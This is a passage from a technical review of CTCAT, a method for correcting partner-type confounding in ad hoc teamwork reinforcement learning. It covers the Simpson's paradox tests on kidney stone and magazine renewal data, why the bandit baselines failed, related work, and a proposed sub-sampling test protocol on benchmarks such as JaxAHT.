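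The score treats every choice other than behaviour 1 as equally wrong. With U, choosing behaviour 3 instead lowers success by only 9 percentage points, compared with 34 for behaviour 2 and 72 for behaviour 4. Some of these errors may matter even less than the averages suggest. For example, if the agent has just watched U set off towards prey 2, any behaviour with prey 2 on its list may do well. Reporting the success lost with U would better show the harm.

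### Kidney stones and magazine renewals

The other two tests use records in which the reversal was already known. The first set comes from a study of kidney stone treatment that Charig and colleagues published in 1986. The size of the stone plays the part of the partner instance, and the operation is the behaviour:

| | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
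| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery has the higher recovery rate for both small and large stones, but closed surgery has the higher rate overall. Small stones are easier to treat, and they made up 77% of the closed operations but only 25% of the open ones.

The second set comes from Clifford Wagner's 1982 article on Simpson's paradox. The publishers of *American History Illustrated* found that 51% of subscribers renewed in January 1979 and 64% in February. When they divided the subscribers by how they had subscribed, January was ahead in every category:

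| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 2,918 of 3,594 (81%) | 704 of 884 (80%) |
| Previous renewal | 14,488 of 18,364 (79%) | 3,907 of 5,140 (76%) |
| Direct mail | 1,783 of 2,986 (60%) | 1,134 of 2,224 (51%) |
| Subscription service | 4,343 of 20,862 (21%) | 122 of 864 (14%) |
| Catalogue agent | 13 of 149 (9%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| All subscribers | 23,545 of 45,955 (51%) | 5,869 of 9,157 (64%) |

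Xing and colleagues swap the two numbers in February's total, printing 9,157 of 5,869 instead of 5,869 of 9,157, but their percentage is right. Most of the reversal comes from the subscription services' customers, who seldom renewed and made up 45% of January's subscribers but 9% of February's.

Xing and colleagues turned the tables into learning problems by simulating outcomes from the recorded rates, with random noise added to the success probabilities. They then compared CTCAT with ordinary Q-learning, running each method ten times. Another check is to stratify the original tables and weight the rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of all patients or subscribers. For open surgery, this gives 0.931 × 357/700 + 0.730 × 343/700 = 0.83.

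| | Open surgery | Closed surgery | January | February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Q-learning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| CTCAT | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Stratified average | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Q-learning reproduced the raw averages, and CTCAT came within about one point of the stratified averages, as the algebra predicts. The tests therefore confirm that the algorithm calculates correctly in a running learner, even with noisy rewards. The magazine data is the harder of the two cases because five sixths of the records come from January. A February subscriber from a subscription service gets a weight of about 4.2.

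Neither data set has a known causal answer, though. Nobody assigned the operations at random, and stone size may not have been the only influence on the choice. Even if size was the only confounder, the 700 patients leave some doubt about which operation was better, because the stratified difference of 5.4 percentage points in favour of open surgery has a 95% interval from about −1 to +12. CTCAT's reported margins of ±0.02 are much narrower because they reflect only the variation between simulated runs, all of which use the recorded rates as if they were the true ones.

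The magazine example also fits the causal graph less well, because no publisher chose a month to suit each subscriber. The mix probably differed because the channels had sold subscriptions at different times. Adjusting for the channel makes the months more comparable, but it can't establish that readers preferred January's content, since other things may have changed between the months.

No people took part as partners in what Xing and colleagues call "real-world scenarios". The patients and subscribers are counts in a table, so they do not act alongside the agent, learn its habits or respond to earlier choices. In all three tests the agent makes one choice and receives one outcome, so there is no evidence yet on whether CTCAT works when the agent changes its behaviour during a task.

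### Why the bandit algorithms failed

The same tables include four bandit algorithms, which learn by repeatedly choosing between options and seeing what they earn. All four ended up preferring the wrong option in both tasks:

| | Open surgery | Closed surgery | January | February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| EXP3 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Optimistic Q-learning | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
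| Thompson sampling | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.65 |

This result seems to come from how the simulator drew patients, so it may not be evidence that an agent cannot escape type confounding by experimenting for itself. In a live trial, each patient would arrive before the algorithm chose an operation. About half would have small stones under either operation, and closed surgery would succeed 78% of the time. The bandits estimated 83% or 84%, close to the raw average. The simulator apparently drew each patient after the choice, from the mix recorded for that operation, so choosing closed surgery produced a patient with small stones 77% of the time.

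Exploration cannot remove the bias, because the simulator recreates it with every choice. In a clinic, a bandit that ignored stone size would assign operations to patients regardless of difficulty, and it should learn that open surgery is better if the recorded rates are right. The comparison is a fair test of learning from a confounded log, but it provides little evidence about live learning.

The very low figures have a different cause. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of the recorded cases, so the estimate of 0.14 is far below both its naive and its causal value. UCB1 and Thompson sampling probably stopped trying open surgery early, before their running estimates had risen far from their starting point.

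### Replication and related work

A search in December 2026 found no independent replication of these experiments, no direct extension of CTCAT and no public code for it. Xing and colleagues suggested studying teams of more than two agents, and also partners who can communicate, but nobody appears to have done either for type confounding.

The underlying problem was already familiar in other parts of machine learning. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) used a kidney stone example to explain confounding to reinforcement learning researchers. In *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning*, Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy (2019) ran simulations based on Simpson's paradox and corrected the bias with the logged probability of each action. These papers support the general method, but neither tests it on unfamiliar partners.

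More recent work on ad hoc teamwork makes the question more relevant but does not answer it. *Ad Hoc Teamwork via Offline Goal-Based Decision Transformers* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent entirely on a data set of past interactions, because live training with carefully designed partners may be infeasible. A skew in that data set could matter a great deal. *PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also learns from stored interactions. It generates actions with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it step by step, and during training it also predicts the team's return. A confounded log might distort those predictions. The paper's survey of earlier work does not mention type confounding, but its data collection offers some protection by drawing the partners at the start of each episode.

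In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train the agent against the least favourable mix of partners instead of assuming a particular mix. They report better robustness than self-play or best-response training in cooperative cooking tasks. Their method addresses uncertainty about the partners at deployment, but not differences in the partner mix between behaviours in the training data.

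### Building a test from random pairings

A better test would start with data in which behaviours and partners were paired at random, then add confounding on purpose. Researchers in causal inference do this with randomised trials. *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (2020) describes how to take a biased sub-sample of a trial, apply a correction to it, and compare the result with the estimate from the full trial.

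Suppose Alice chooses between the two behaviours by coin toss for 4,000 stays, and each behaviour gets 1,000 kittens and 1,000 adults. The tester then randomly draws a "wanted" behaviour for each cat according to Alice's old habits, with behaviour 1 drawn for 25% of kittens and 75% of adults. The tester keeps a record only if the wanted behaviour matches the one the cat actually got. On average, this leaves 250 kittens and 750 adults under behaviour 1 and the reverse under behaviour 2, which reproduces her original confounded table. The full 4,000 stays show that behaviour 2 leads by ten points, so the tester can check whether a correction recovers that lead from the roughly 2,000 records kept.

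A poorly chosen rule for dropping records can invalidate the test. *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* (2023) proves that some earlier sub-sampling algorithms can produce data from which no method could recover the trial's answer, even with unlimited records. A correction tested on such data would fail even if it were sound. A simpler mistake is to change the population mix by accident. If Alice's coin had chosen behaviour 1 for 70% of stays, the matching rule would keep 40% of kittens and 60% of adults. To avoid this, the tester can keep each record with a probability proportional to the wanted probability of its behaviour divided by the coin's probability of choosing that behaviour.

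The tester can also weight the records instead of deleting them, which uses the whole trial. *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* found that weighting gave similar results to deletion for methods that accept weights.

### A test protocol

The following protocol uses the predator-prey numbers as an example, but it would work with any set of fixed behaviours and identifiable partners.

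1. **Measure the causal values first.** Run every behaviour with every training partner many times, pairing them at random. Average the results over a stated population mix. Check that one behaviour is best with every partner, since otherwise the type itself may be at fault.
2. **Vary the skew in small steps.** Go from an even split to one in which some pairings never occur. In the predator-prey task, an unweighted learner should switch from behaviour 1 to behaviour 2 when the split passes about 65% to 35%. A corrected learner should keep its estimates near 0.68 and 0.47, though they will get noisier. At 100% there is no overlap, and a good method should report that it has no answer.
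3. **Increase the number of training records separately.** Keep the skew and the length of observation fixed, so that only the sample size changes.
4. **Include an unweighted control and a stratified one.** The unweighted learner should be identical to the corrected one in every other respect. The stratified learner should have the same partner identities, to show whether a more complicated correction adds anything.
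5. **Train a reference agent on randomly paired data.** Its performance shows what the learning method can achieve without confounding. If the reference agent also chooses badly, the problem lies elsewhere.
6. **Test with partners held back from training.** Report the outcome lost by each choice as well as how often the agent chose correctly.

A 70% to 30% split is a useful setting for the third step, because the naive values are then close, at 0.57 for behaviour 1 and 0.63 for behaviour 2. If each learner picks whichever of the two has the higher estimate, a normal approximation predicts:

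| Records per behaviour | Unweighted learner picks behaviour 1 | Stratified learner picks behaviour 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32% | 99% |
| 100 | 18% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | Over 99% |

The unweighted learner should do worse with more data, because it will no longer get the right answer by chance. Checking this would directly test the claim that Xing and colleagues set out to examine with longer observations.

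The comparison with the reference agent should allow for the information lost to weighting. When two partners are equally common overall but the records of a behaviour split s to 1 − s between them, the effective sample size is 4s(1 − s) times the number of records. That is 84% at a 70% split, 36% at 90% and 4% at 99%. A corrected learner with 2,500 records per behaviour at the 90% split should do about as well as a reference agent with 900. If it does much worse, the correction has a fault other than the noise that weighting adds.

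The tester also needs a measure of the skew that works with more than two partners. One option is the average, over all records, of the logarithm of the propensity divided by the behaviour's overall share:

skew = Σ_n p(n | θ) Σ_π p(π | n, θ) · log [ p(π | n, θ) / p(π | θ) ]

This measure is zero when behaviour and partner are unrelated. With natural logarithms, it is 0.13 for Alice's records and 0.18 for the skewed predator-prey buffers. Ma and colleagues use the same quantity for diagnosis. They train a policy to imitate the logged choices and compare its probabilities with the logged ones. If the policy lacks a variable that the original agent acted on, some gap between the two will remain however long the policy trains. A remaining gap can also mean that the policy's model is too simple. The measure covers only the link between partner and behaviour, so a large value is harmless if all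 the partners are equally difficult.

### Running the test on current benchmarks

*JaxAHT* provides most of the parts for such a test. For each task, it publishes a matrix of returns for every pairing of an evaluation partner with a best-response policy. The best-response policies can serve as the fixed behaviours, and the matrix gives approximate starting values. For some partners in the food-gathering game, the highest possible return is known exactly, because the researchers could write an optimal partner by hand. The policies are public, so a tester can run any pairing as often as necessary.

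Finding a suitable type would take some work, because the library's designers wanted partners that need different responses, and most rows of the matrix favour a different policy. But some groups of partners, especially those trained with the same algorithm, also do well with each other's best responses. A tester could search these groups for partners that share a best response but differ in difficulty.

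The tester would have to add CTCAT, the skewed log and learners that train on it. Computing time should not be a major obstacle. *JaxAHT* reports training 300 copies of LIAM on a small task in 126 minutes on one graphics processor. Testing six levels of skew at five sample sizes, with ten repetitions of each combination, would also take 300 runs, although learning from a log may be faster or slower.

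The test should use raw returns. *JaxAHT* reports results as a fraction of the best return achievable with each partner, which is sensible for comparing agents but can hide type confounding. If one behaviour is the best response to every partner, it scores 1 with all of them and no other behaviour can score higher, so no mix of partners can reverse the ranking. In Alice's shop, behaviour 2 would score 1 with both kittens and adults, while behaviour 1 would score 0.75 with kittens and 0.875 with adults. In her original records, behaviour 2 would then average 1 and behaviour 1 would average 0.84.

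Rescaling rewards in this way during training might itself protect the ranking, though not the values of the other behaviours. It would require knowing who each partner is and the best return possible with that partner. That best return is hard to determine, since agents trained with many partners sometimes beat the library's estimates of it.

The library's human games, which paired people with bots at random, could provide a first test with people as partners. A tester could sort the players by skill, judged from their other recorded games, and keep a skewed sub-sample, as in Alice's shop. The 1,299 games are spread over four versions of the task and several kinds of bot, so the sub-sample would probably reveal a bias only if it were large. Removing low-scoring players may also have distorted the full data set, which serves as the reference.

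The benchmark from Jing and colleagues could be used to test whether adapting agents produce a harmful skew by themselves, which is the other main gap. Its logs follow agents as they learn, and its test partners come from a different source than its training partners. A tester could label each episode by the role the agent took, such as fetching ingredients or delivering dishes, and measure how the partner mix differs between roles. The tester could then run each role with every partner in random order to measure how far the averages in the log are from the causal values.
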